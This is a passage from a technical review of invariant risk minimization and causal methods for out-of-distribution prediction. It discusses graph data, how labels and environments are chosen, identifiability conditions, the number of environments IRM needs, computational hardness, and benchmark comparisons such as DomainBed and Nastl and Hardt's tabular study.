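Another experiment tested whether a model could tell if a person in a photograph was smiling, when the label was correlated with gender in the training data. The additional information was a set of annotations such as "young", "chubby" and "big nose". Accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6 percent with one annotation, the same as for ERM, and 67.3 percent with seven. IRM, with environments based on gender, scored 75.0 percent. Nobody had to identify gender as the problem for the method, but people did have to describe the faces in other ways.

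### Molecules and other graphs

The problem is harder for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. To predict what a molecule does, researchers hope to find the part responsible, such as a group of atoms, and ignore the rest. Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, point out that the boundary between the two is often unclear, whereas in a photograph we can usually tell the object from the background. Researchers can also define the environments in several plausible ways. A standard collection of drug data divides molecules by core structure, size or the laboratory test that measured their activity.

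Most graph data have no environment labels. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes two common responses, creating new environments by altering and mixing graphs, and modeling the distribution of the hidden environments first. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) groups similar graphs into clusters when a dataset has no environments.

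*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) shows that creating new environments can lead a model to rely on spurious features. Suppose the invariant part of a graph agrees with the label 75 percent of the time, and the spurious part 80 or 90 percent. Some methods guess which part is invariant, attach it to the other part of a randomly chosen graph, and keep the original label. If the guess is wrong, they keep the spurious part and shuffle the invariant one. In the new graphs, the spurious part still agrees with the label 85 percent of the time, but the invariant part agrees only 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

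Inferring the environments has not worked much better. Chen and colleagues tested two methods that do this, MoleOOD and GIL, on eight datasets, six of them about drugs. The two methods averaged 61.8 and 63.7, compared with 65.8 for ERM. Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, looks for what graphs of the same class share, whether an ordinary model classifies them correctly or not. It averaged 73.6, but most of the gain over ERM came from a graph version of Colored MNIST. On the other seven datasets, GALA averaged 74.3 and ERM 72.1.

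GALA's guarantee needs an assumption that Chen and colleagues call variation consistency. Whichever part is more closely related to the label in one environment must also be more closely related to it in the others. This assumption doesn't resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, although Chen and colleagues say it does. In Lin and colleagues' example, colour agrees with the label more often than shape does in every environment of both versions. Both versions therefore satisfy the assumption, yet they have the same pooled data and different invariant features. The assumption does exclude history B in the table above, because shape and colour are equally reliable in its second source.

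Shen and colleagues do not model environments. Their method learns several typical examples, or prototypes, for each class and trains the model to match each graph to a prototype of the right class. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on 11 datasets. But the method learns only from graphs and labels, so the theorem applies to it too. Its success suggests that its built-in assumptions suit these datasets, but does not show that it can identify invariant features in general.

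### What the label records

Someone also has to choose what the model should predict. The dialogue at the end of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma, shows how much depends on this choice. Eric raises the objection mentioned in the first chapter, that pictures cause their labels when the labels are annotations. Several people often label the same picture to make the answer as predictable as possible. If annotators everywhere work the same way, the relation between pictures and labels is the same everywhere.

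On this account, the stable mechanism that the model learns is human labelling. A perfectly invariant cow classifier outputs "cow" whenever the annotators would choose that label. The invariance test then partly measures agreement with human judgment, so it can't check that judgment independently.

How people label the data also affects which features pass. If annotators use the surrounding field to decide that a brown blur is a cow, the field is one of the causes of the label, and a causal test gives no basis for rejecting it. If annotators in two countries disagree about what counts as a cow, the labelling mechanism differs between the countries, and even the animal's shape may fail the test.

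Irma concludes that ERM has a good chance of success when the labels are annotations. The paper's own example of cows on beaches seems to conflict with this, since people could easily label those pictures. Eric says that ERM can still get into trouble when the relation between picture and label is the same on beaches but the training data contain hardly any beaches. Irma adds that large networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that a large green area is simpler to detect than a cow. On this reading, the cow classifier fails because of gaps in its data and its tendency to learn simple features, not because the relation between pictures and labels has changed.

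Irma contrasts this with an X-ray labelled with the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient. The biopsy result depends on the tissue, not on what anyone sees in the X-ray. The tumour affects both the X-ray and the biopsy, so the relation between them can change, for instance with a new scanner. Irma expects a search for invariance to be more useful here.

A biopsy result is a better label for someone who wants a test that doesn't rely on human judgment, but nothing in the image causes that result, so a rule that allows only causal features would reject even the tumour's shadow. A weaker rule, requiring only that a feature's relation to the label be stable across certain hospitals and scanners, could keep some features, but someone would have to choose the hospitals and scanners.

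Someone also chose the biopsy result over other labels, such as a radiologist's opinion or whether the patient was alive five years later. A faint texture that radiologists overlook might help predict the biopsy result, but it can't influence a radiologist's opinion. The choice of label can therefore change which features are useful and which are stable.

### Does choosing the question decide the answer?

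A defender of invariance can accept all of this and reply that choosing a question is different from choosing its answer. A researcher who decides to test whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 60 has not decided whether it does. Similarly, someone who sorts X-rays by hospital and uses biopsies as labels has said nothing about metal tokens or lung shadows, and the result may surprise them.

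Lin and colleagues' experiment supports this reply. Given the record of environments, IRM relied on shape in one version and colour in the other, and nobody had to say which was the more reasonable basis for classifying a digit.

Environments can also come from nature or from experiments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares environments to the groups in a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people to a change and not others. One environment acts as the control group and the others as treatment groups. In the yeast experiments described earlier, scientists made the change themselves by deleting genes.

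The reply doesn't work for many of the benchmarks in this field. To define the group "waterbirds on land", someone must already have decided that the background is the feature to worry about, so the environments depend on the judgment that the test was supposed to make unnecessary. Methods for correcting models often depend on the same kind of judgment. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several of these methods, and all but one need labels that mark a suspect attribute, such as a watermark or the colour of the background.

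The reply works better for hospitals, dates and places, which people record for other reasons. Even then, people can need to make further decisions before accepting the test's results. Suppose that a shadow on the lung appears in 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of patients without it, at every hospital. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays in the first chapter were positive for pneumonia, so about 80 percent of patients with the shadow there would have the disease. At NIH, where about 1 percent were positive, the figure would be about 7 percent. The shadow fails the invariance test, even though it is what a physician would look for. It would pass if we balanced the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, but that means deciding that a feature can be good even if its predictive value changes with how common the disease is.

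Natural experiments need a similar decision. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* assumes that the causal mechanisms stay the same while the distributions of their inputs change. Someone who knows how a particular set of hospitals works has to judge whether this is plausible there. Unlike a preference for human-like reasons, this is a factual judgment that can be right or wrong, but it still has to come from outside the data.

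The range of environments matters too. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example with two causes of the label:

Y ← X₁ + c · X₂ + noise

Here c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others, and X₁, X₂ and the noise all have the same variance. Across all the environments, only X₁ has a stable relation to Y, so IRM should drop X₂. Among the environments where c is 1, both features have a stable relation to Y, and a model that uses both has half the mean squared error of one that uses only X₁. Choraria and colleagues suggest that language works like this, because the same expression can have different connotations in different communities. A word can be a reliable sign of hostility in one online forum and of friendship in another. Whether the word is a good feature depends on whether we want one model for both forums or one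 for each.

This choice is about where to use the model, so a defender can still say that it isn't a judgment about the word. But anyone who already knows how the word behaves can get either verdict by choosing which forums to include. Adding a single environment can change the verdict. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, two different sets of features were invariant across two environments, but only one was still invariant after a third was added. The defender's reply is therefore much more convincing when people choose the environments before they know which features will pass.

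## What invariance identifies, and how many environments it needs

Even if everyone agrees on the label and the environments, and nobody chose them to get a particular result, the features that pass an invariance test may not be causes of the label. Whether they are depends on how the environments differ and, for IRM, on how many there are.

### Which sets of variables pass

Patel's theorem, mentioned earlier with the virus example, shows that when the environments vary enough, every invariant set of features contains all of the label's causal parents and none of its effects. Conversely, every such set is invariant as long as no environment changes how the label arises from its causes.

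The parents are therefore not the only invariant set. Suppose we add household size to the virus example, and it affects the amount of virus, Y, only through the dose. Once we know the dose, household size gives us no more information about Y. Dose and household size together therefore predict Y in the same way in every environment, so they form an invariant set even though household size is not a parent. The parents are the smallest invariant set, and the only variables that all the invariant sets share, which is why ICP intersects the sets that pass.

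"Vary enough" stands for two conditions:

- **Parent activation.** If a set lacks any parent, the label's relation to that set differs between at least two environments.
- **Descendant activation.** If a set contains any effect of the label, the label's relation to that set differs between at least two environments.

The three cities in the virus example show how each condition can fail. Parent activation fails between the first city and the one with the less precise test, where the empty set passed. Descendant activation fails between the first city and the one where doses vary more, where the set containing both the dose and the test reading passed. ICP's guarantee doesn't depend on either condition. When they fail, ICP finds fewer causes, but with a valid invariance test it still rarely returns a false one.

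Looking for the smallest invariant set offers less protection. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which a variable stands in for a parent that it influences. In the virus example, hours of exposure could stand in for the dose. If an hour leads to the same average dose in every city, with the same spread around it, hours predict Y the same way everywhere, and {hours} is as small as {dose}. Data from a city where people wear masks would reveal the difference, because an hour there leads to a smaller dose.

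Parent activation can fail even when the environments change every parent. If the label levels off at high values of its parents, a large change in one parent can push the label onto the flat part of the curve, where changes in the other parents have no effect. Patel notes that whether changes have cancelled out in this way can't be determined from data.

Patel checked the theorem on eight random models, each with eight candidate variables, three of them parents. With a sample size of 1,000, the test always accepted the full set of parents, both alone and with one added variable that was not an effect. It rejected every set that contained only some of the parents, and every effect tested alone. In a harder simulation with 1,000 candidates, Patel measured the overlap between the true parents and the intersection of the accepted sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.41 when the environments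 changed every parent and 0.03 when they changed none. When no parent changed, the method returned almost nothing, rather than wrong variables.

### When the statistical test is wrong

The theorem applies to exact distributions, but an analyst has only samples and must use a statistical test. Patel compared several tests on the true set of parents, where every rejection is a mistake. The intended error rate was 5 percent.

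| Test | Parents wrongly rejected, linear relation | Parents wrongly rejected, relation that levels off | Added effect correctly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare records with similar predictions | 49.3% | 24.0% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 6.0% | 16.0% | 86% |
| Flexible model, compare records with similar features | 6.7% | 8.7% | 28% |

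The first test fits one regression to all the data, groups records with similar predictions, and compares the errors across environments within each group. But records with similar predictions can have very different features. If the regression fits some of those features slightly worse than others, and the environments differ in which features are common, the errors will differ across environments and the test will wrongly detect a change in the label's relation to the features.

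The generalised covariance measure is an existing test that requires estimating which environment a record came from, based on its features. When environments differ a lot, the features almost determine the environment, and the estimate becomes too unreliable for the test to work.

Patel adopted the last test in the table. Its error rate is close to the intended one, but if someone adds an effect of the label to the parents, the test detects this only 28 percent of the time. The difficulty is that invariance is informative only if environments differ, but environments that differ too much have few comparable records.

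ICP's own test can fail in the opposite direction, by accepting a set that isn't invariant. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is X₁ plus a measurement error. X₁ has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while the measurement error has variance 4 and then 1. The coefficient of Y on X₂ is 1/5 in the first environment and 4/5 in the second, so the relation clearly changes. But the faster version of ICP fits one regression to the pooled data, where the coefficient is 1/2. The residual is then

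Y − X₂/2 = X₁/2 − (measurement error)/2 + noise

and its variance is 5/4 plus the variance of the noise in both environments. ICP compares only the means and variances of these residuals, so it accepts {X₂} however much data there is. It also accepts {X₁}, and since the two sets share no variable, it returns nothing. It has missed a real cause, though it hasn't named a false one.

### How many environments IRM needs

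The main theorem for IRM covers linear models and gives a number of environments that is enough. Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of the representation Φ, which is the number of independent combinations of inputs that it keeps. If there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and none of them is redundant, any rule that is invariant across them is also invariant across all the other environments the theorem covers. Two random halves of one dataset would be redundant, for example. The reasoning is that each new environment adds equations that the rule has to satisfy, until only truly invariant rules are left.

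The IRM simulations had ten causes and ten effects, so d = 20. A representation that keeps exactly the ten causes has r = 10, and the formula gives 20 − 10 + 2 = 12, so 13 environments are enough. If the representation keeps only one combination of inputs, the formula gives 20 − 1 + 20 = 39, so the theorem requires 40. IRM recovered the causes well in those simulations with only three environments, so a particular problem can need far fewer than the theorem requires.

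Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training environments IRM needs for a simple type of classification problem. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while dₑ "environmental" features have a relation that varies. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of all these features, then, apart from some degenerate cases, IRM finds the best invariant rule if and only if there are more than dₑ training environments.

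Their proof constructs a rule that outperforms the correct one when there are few environments. In a small version with made-up numbers, cows and camels are equally common, and a score for the animal's shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels in every country. Two background scores, for greenness and dampness, average 2 and 1 for cows in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second. The averages for camels are the negatives of these. All the scores vary independently around their averages, with variance 1.

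Neither background score has a stable relation to the label. But their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so it passes the invariance test. In a new country where both background scores average −1 for cows and 1 for camels, the sum is misleading:

| The rule uses | Accuracy in the two training countries | Accuracy in the new country |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 84.1% | 84.1% |
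| Sum of background scores | 98.3% | 7.9% |
| Shape and sum | 99.0% | 19.7% |

IRM picks the most accurate invariant rule, which is the last one. A linear model trained in the ordinary way would learn the same rule here, so IRM offers no protection. Adding the new country to the training data solves the problem, because no weighted sum of the two background scores has the same nonzero relation to the label in all three countries. The training data then covers three environments for two environmental features, as the theorem requires.

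Photographs probably have far more environmental features than there are environments available. Patel's simulations with 1,000 candidate variables had only five environments and four parents. A linear version of IRMv1 picked four variables, and none of them was a parent.

### Why networks can escape the constraint

The threshold applies only to linear representations. For nonlinear ones, such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a rule can look invariant in training without being so elsewhere. They construct it in two parts:

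1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features of each class in each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all the training data. Inside the balls, the rule uses only the invariant features.
2. Outside the balls, the rule uses every feature, as ordinary training would.

Hardly any training examples fall outside the balls, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. With 100 environmental features and a moderate radius, the share outside is at most about four in a million. But if a new environment is far enough from the training ones, almost all its data fall outside the balls, and the rule behaves like one trained without IRM. If the environmental features there also predict the wrong label strongly enough, the rule gets nearly everything wrong.

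This proves that such a rule exists, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof also depends on environments that barely overlap. Still, the proof shows that the number of environments alone can't provide a general guarantee for networks. Without some restriction on the network, training data can't determine what it does with unfamiliar inputs.

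### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would improve them, which is a weaker test than IRM's. Kamath and colleagues found a case where a predictor that uses a spurious feature passes the IRMv1 test.

They reduced Colored MNIST to a label Y and two features, shape X₁ and colour X₂, each equal to 1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10 percent of the time everywhere. Colour disagrees 20 percent of the time in one training environment and 25 percent in the other. Consider rules of the form w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ with squared error. Write a for the average of X₁Y, which is 0.8, and b for the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when

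w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂, which has two kinds of solution:

- If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is either 0 or a. The rule 0.8X₁ is the invariant rule that IRM is supposed to find.
- If w₂ is not zero, then w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)), or about ±0.33. These rules use colour.

The value of b does not appear in the solutions, so the rules that use colour have zero penalty no matter how reliable colour is. Adding more environments of this kind can't rule them out. Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors.

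The rule with w₂ = 0.33 incurs no penalty because its errors cancel. When shape and colour are both 1, it predicts 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, it predicts 0.29, but the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't improve the fit. IRM would reject the rule because the average label for a given prediction differs between environments.

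The table shows mean squared errors, including for an environment where colour disagrees with the label 90 percent of the time.

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRM | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Kamath and colleagues report half of each squared error, so their figures are doubled here. For ERM with colour reversed, they give 0.28, but the predictions they list imply 0.30, so the figure used here is twice 0.30. With either value, IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the reversed environment, and increasing the penalty makes IRMv1 rely more on colour.

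All three rules in this example choose the label that shape indicates, so they are right 90 percent of the time in every environment, and using colour harms only the confidence of their predictions. The rules that use colour exist only when shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6 percent of the time or more than about 85.4 percent. In the original Colored MNIST the figure is 25 percent, so these rules don't exist there. When Kamath and colleagues trained the original network on images where shape disagrees with the label 10 percent of the time, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

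Solving the original IRM problem exactly would remove this gap but not every difficulty. Kamath and colleagues describe a task in which two features each have a perfectly stable relation to the label, but no invariant rule can combine them. When the second feature is zero, it carries no information. If it is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM selects it over the first feature, which would be safer because the second may be zero almost all the time elsewhere.

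Random variation in the data is another problem. Kamath and colleagues simulated it in a version with three environments. Shape originally disagreed with the label 25 percent of the time in all three, and they changed the rates to 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 percent, with similar small changes for colour. When they required the IRMv1 penalty to be exactly zero, the only solution left was to predict zero for every input. A moderate penalty still gave a useful rule, but nobody has a principled way to choose its size.

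### The cost of searching

Even with enough environments and unlimited data, finding an invariant set can take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a seemingly easy version of the problem. There are two environments, all relations are linear, and the analyst knows every variance and covariance exactly. The task is only to decide whether any set of variables has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero.

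They proved that this task is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the number of variables, would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The proof translates logic puzzles into regression problems. Solving a puzzle means setting each of its variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, and the solutions correspond to invariant sets. Checking whether a set is invariant takes only two regressions, but finding an invariant set may require a search that is not much faster than trying one set after another.

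Gu and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even when the environments vary enough to determine the answer, so ambiguity isn't the cause. It also stays hard if the whole distribution must be invariant, as in ICP, or if every set that fails invariance does so by a wide margin. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help either, because no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable prediction error. In ordinary regression, by contrast, fast methods can predict well without finding exactly the right variables.

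The result is about the worst case, and real datasets may be much easier than regressions built from logic puzzles. Gu and colleagues propose a faster method that adds a penalty for each variable, based on how much predictions could change between environments when the model includes it. A small search budget is enough if the variables have a simple structure, but nobody knows in advance whether they do. Zhang and colleagues use software that discards whole groups of sets of variables once it can prove that none of them beats the best set so far. The software can prove that its answer is the best, or show how far from the best it could be, but in the worst case it still has to search a huge number of sets.

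### Fewer environments, more assumptions

Some methods extract more information from each environment by checking more than the regression coefficients. An example from Gu and colleagues shows why this can help. Y is the sum of a cause, X₁, and noise, each with variance 1/2, so Y has variance 1. X₂ is an effect, equal to sY plus noise of variance 1, where s is 1/2 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The coefficient of Y on X₂ is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. X₂ therefore passes a test of coefficients, even though Y's effect on X₂ differs between the environments. Accuracy doesn't distinguish X₂ from X₁ either, since predicting Y from either one gives an average squared error of 0.5.

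The mean squared error for X₁ is 0.5 in both environments, but for X₂ it is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Zhang and colleagues require both the coefficients and the error to be constant, which excludes X₂ without a third environment. In the main version of their method, they assume that the relation is linear, that no hidden variable affects both the label and its candidate causes, and that the noise in the label is the same in every environment. Because of the last assumption, their method would reject the true cause in the example used to introduce IRM, as ICP does.

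Another option is to compare percentiles instead of averages. In the same example, with normal noise, the 90th percentile of Y given X₂ is 0.4X₂ + 1.15 in the first environment and 0.4X₂ + 0.57 in the second. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) develops a method for finding stable relations at a chosen percentile, which can exclude variables that pass a test based on averages. The method assumes a linear relation at that percentile and still needs environments that vary enough to expose the spurious variables. Its guarantees apply only to the best solution of a difficult optimization problem, which an algorithm may not find.

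*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only three environments and an already trained model. The method replaces a feature's values with values from a reference environment and measures how much the model's predictions change on average. It classifies the feature as causal if that average change is the same whichever environment the records came from.

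Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, for linear models, their method perfectly separates causal features from spurious ones, but the proof assumes that causal features have the same distribution in every environment and that spurious ones shift by unequal amounts. Under those assumptions, the score depends only on how each feature's distribution shifts, not on its relation to the label. They acknowledge that if a cause of a disease is more common at one hospital than another, the method could therefore count it as spurious. This makes the method better suited to environments that differ in equipment than to those that differ in patients.

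Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM. The inputs and labels must have finitely many possible values, and a single formula must describe how each environment's distribution depends on an underlying setting that varies between environments. The formula must be *analytic*, meaning its values over any small range of settings determine its values everywhere.

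Without that assumption, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. In their counterexample, the dial runs from 0 to 1. Up to 1/4, turning it changes only how often colour disagrees with the label, and beyond 1/4 it changes only how often shape disagrees with it. Someone with unlimited data from every setting below 1/4 would conclude that shape is invariant, which is false beyond 1/4.

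## Whether invariant or causal features predict better in new settings

We can't tell whether a method improves predictions just from whether it identifies causes. Researchers have tested predictions directly by training one model with an invariance method and another with ERM, then comparing their *out-of-distribution accuracy*, meaning their accuracy in an environment that wasn't in the training data. On photographs, drawings, medical records and survey data, ERM has usually done at least as well as the invariance methods.

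### DomainBed

By 2020, there were dozens of methods for predicting in new environments, but researchers had tested them on different data, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared the methods under equal conditions. Both had helped to invent IRM, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. Their software, DomainBed, covered nine methods at first and fourteen in the version published in 2021, which is the source of the numbers below. It used seven collections of images:

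- Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, in which each environment has digits turned by a different angle.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which show the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and sketches.
- VLCS, which combines four older collections of photographs.
- Terra Incognita, which has camera-trap pictures from four of the locations that Beery and colleagues studied.

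Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every environment. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate and penalty weight. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in total. The table shows average accuracy in percent for four of the methods. CORAL had the highest average of all fourteen methods. It makes the mean and covariance of the features match across environments, regardless of how the features relate to the label.

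| Collection | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

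No method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one made more difference than any of the methods, raising ERM's average by almost four points on the five collections that don't consist of digits.

These results depend on how the researchers chose among the 20 settings. For the table, they picked the settings that did best on held-out images from the training environments. They also tried leaving out one training environment at a time and testing on it, and using images from the test environment itself. They don't consider the last a valid test, because in practice nobody has those images. They say that no method beat ERM by more than one point whichever way they chose, but when they left out one training environment at a time, CORAL averaged 65.0 percent and ERM 63.2, a difference of 1.8 points.

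The choice of settings mattered most for IRM on Colored MNIST. The 52 percent in the table is an average over three test environments. In two of them colour is a good guide to the label, and both IRM and ERM scored about 72 or 73 percent. The third is the test environment of the original experiment, where colour is right only 10 percent of the time and IRM had scored 66.9 percent. Accuracy there was as follows:

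| Images used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| A training environment left out in turn | 10.0 | 23.1 | 10.1 |
| Images from the test environment | 28.7 | 58.5 | 55.2 |

In the first row, all three methods did about as well as a rule that uses only colour. Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, so held-out images from those environments favour settings that make a network use it. In the second row, leaving out one of the two training environments gives IRM only one to train on, with no other to compare it with. Its result of 23.1 percent also has a standard error of 10.7 points. IRM removed much of the network's reliance on colour only when someone could check the settings against an environment where colour is misleading.

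IRM scored lower than ERM on each of the other six collections when the settings for both were chosen using images from the test environment. IRM's small leads on VLCS and Terra Incognita in the first table also disappeared under both of the other ways of choosing settings.

The near-ties in the first table are weaker evidence than they look. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that many of these methods behave like ERM at some settings, for example when the penalty's weight is close to zero. A method can therefore match ERM because tuning led to such a setting. They also stress that their negative result applies only to the conditions they tested. They doubt that the collections are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label some, and they suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

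### Later comparisons

Other researchers have found much the same. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that most methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST, but not by a significant margin on realistic ones. In the 2025 experiments by Yoshida and Slavakis, described earlier, ERM still slightly outperformed a new variant of IRM on PACS. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, who are trying to make causal knowledge useful for prediction, also accept that ERM often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks (*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, 2026).

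Comparisons on images have become harder to interpret because many current models train on huge collections of web images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a 2025 workshop talk, points out that these collections may already contain the environments that the tests treat as new. A model that has seen millions of sketches isn't generalizing to a new style when it recognizes a sketch. The researchers therefore selected two large training sets, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, from a web collection so that the style of the test images would be new to the model.

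### Sixteen tasks with named features

If IRM predicts worse than ERM on images, the test can't show whether causal features are poor predictors or IRM failed to find them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by using tables of data about people, in which each column has a known meaning. They could then choose the causal features themselves, with help from published research and a medical practitioner.

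They used 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each, a model learned to predict a yes-or-no label in some environments and then faced a new one:

- For income, the environments were regions of the United States, and the new one was New England.
- For unemployment, they were levels of education, and the new one was people without a high school diploma.
- For deaths in hospital, they were types of insurance, and the new one was Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people.

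Nastl and Hardt called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and there is little case that the label affects it. The *arguably causal* features include these, plus features that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the label. *Anti-causal* features are those that the label almost certainly affects, with little case for the reverse. Some features fit none of these definitions, and only the models that used every feature included them.

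In their main example, the label is whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, the environments are racial groups, and the data have 25 features.

| Group | Features | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Sex, education, marital status, having smoked in the past | Research links each to the risk of diabetes, and diabetes is unlikely to change them |
| Added in the arguably causal group (13) | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and others | They affect the risk, but a diagnosis can also change them: people may eat better, or gain weight on insulin |
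| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance | Diabetes raises the risk of the illnesses, and its cost encourages people to get insurance |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many types of model, including ensembles of decision trees and several kinds of neural network. They tuned each type 50 times and picked the best version using only data from the training environments. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

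Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, within statistical error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. On 7 of the tasks, the models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

More information unsurprisingly helps in familiar environments, and the causal group for deaths in hospital had only 5 of the 7,491 available features. But Nastl and Hardt also found no sign that causal features lose less accuracy in a new environment, which a supporter of invariance would expect even if they start from a lower level. Models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop than models with causal features on 7 tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, because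 the models using them predicted the more common outcome. On 15 tasks, the drop with all features was indistinguishable from the drop with arguably causal features. This comparison is more informative because the models with arguably causal features had enough information to predict reasonably well, and adding non-causal features did not make the drop worse.

The differences in accuracy were sometimes tiny. In the diabetes task, the feature groups were within about one percentage point of each other in the new environment. Most people don't have diabetes, so always predicting "no diabetes" is right about 87 percent of the time in the training environments, nearly as often as any of the models. For income, using all the features was roughly 20 points more accurate than always predicting the more common answer. Nastl and Hardt repeated their comparison with *balanced accuracy*, which gives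 equal weight to the group with the label and the group without it, and reached the same conclusions.

### Effects of the label

Five of the tasks had anti-causal features, which a causal test is meant to exclude. On their own, these features did no better in the training environments than always giving the more common answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks.

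For unemployment, the anti-causal features were how many weeks a person had worked in the past year, their usual hours, and whether they had worked in the past week. A change in working patterns could alter how these features relate to unemployment. But people without a diploma apparently didn't differ enough from everyone else for such a change to outweigh the information the features provide.

### Methods that look for causes themselves

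Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods. None of the five did better on any task than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was usually between that of models using the causal features and models using the arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have extracted features similar to those the researchers chose, or that they may predict poorly.

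ICP ran on six tasks and returned causes for only one. On that task, its features predicted about as well as the hand-picked causal features and worse than the arguably causal ones. The PC algorithm, an older method that infers causal relations by testing which variables are independent of each other, returned causes on 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it returned occupation, which is reasonable, but also the number of weeks worked, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect.

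### How far the result reaches

How the features were sorted is open to dispute, so Nastl and Hardt checked how much it mattered. They removed the causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal ones one at a time, and drew 500 random sets of features for each of 14 tasks. They trained another 468,000 models for these checks. Almost no set did significantly better than all the features together.

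The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the label was whether a pupil solved a problem at the first attempt and the environments were schools. Some sets of features predicted better at new schools than the full set did, and all of those sets left out the feature for the skill the problem tests, such as rounding numbers. The skill clearly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, so leaving out a cause improved prediction here. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this and asked others to look into it.

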